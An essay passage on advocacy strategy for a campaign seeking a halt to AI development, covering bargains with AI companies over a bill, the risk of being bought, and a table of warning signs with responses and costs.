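The campaign should refuse to keep the bargain secret, to take money or a seat on a company panel as part of it, to call the bill sufficient, to drop its own demand for a halt permanently, or to criticise groups that continue to make that demand. It could offer instead to campaign mainly for the bill until Congress votes, while still saying that the bill is only a first step. A company that mainly wants the bill should find this acceptable. If it insists on silence, it probably cares more about ending the demand for a halt.

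A temporary silence could still be justified if the bill made a later stop easier, for example by creating a register of AI chips or a regulator with the power to halt training. The campaign's members should vote on the silence, and it would need a published end date. Other groups would also have to keep making the demand in the meantime. The campaign would still lose some supporters by accepting, because they would reasonably suspect that it had been bought.

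A company can also take its offer to whichever group asks for the least. Charlie Bullock was fairly favourable about Anthropic's draft, but thezvi reports that Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". When opinions differ like this, a company can quote the more favourable one to Congress. Campaign groups could agree on minimum terms beforehand, though the talks would be slow and any group could leave once it received a good enough offer.

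### Warning signs and when to withdraw

| Warning sign | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance, donations or calls to legislators fall after a voluntary pledge | Publish which promises the companies have kept, and campaign on the broken ones | Staff time, and friction with companies that kept theirs |
| A campaign leader takes a company post | Announce it at once, end their access to strategy, and have someone else review recent endorsements | Losing the advice of someone experienced |
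| One donor provides more than a third of the budget | Build savings or find other donors before taking more | Slower growth |
| A company's private draft is weaker than its public position | Suspend any endorsement and publish the differences | Legislators may stop sharing drafts |
| A threshold or definition changes between drafts | Let the conditional endorsement lapse until a lawyer has read the change | Delay, perhaps past the vote |
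| The Chinese half of a joint limit disappears | Oppose the bill, or insist on an expiry date shorter than the US lead | Possibly no limit at all |
| Most of the campaign's statements concern its allies' causes | Return to the original demand, and co-sign on other issues | Smaller marches |

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Attendance falls in winter, and someone may take a company job because they need the money. Most of the responses are therefore checks that a campaign can reverse if the explanation turns out to be true.

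Withdrawing support from a bill is much harder to reverse. It may kill a law that would have done some good, and legislators will stop consulting a campaign that withdraws over every amendment. The campaign should withdraw only over changes listed in its endorsement letter, such as a new override of state law, and should warn the bill's sponsors privately before announcing its decision. A short list gives legislators more reason to take the warning seriously, but the campaign will have to accept some bad amendments that nobody thought to include.
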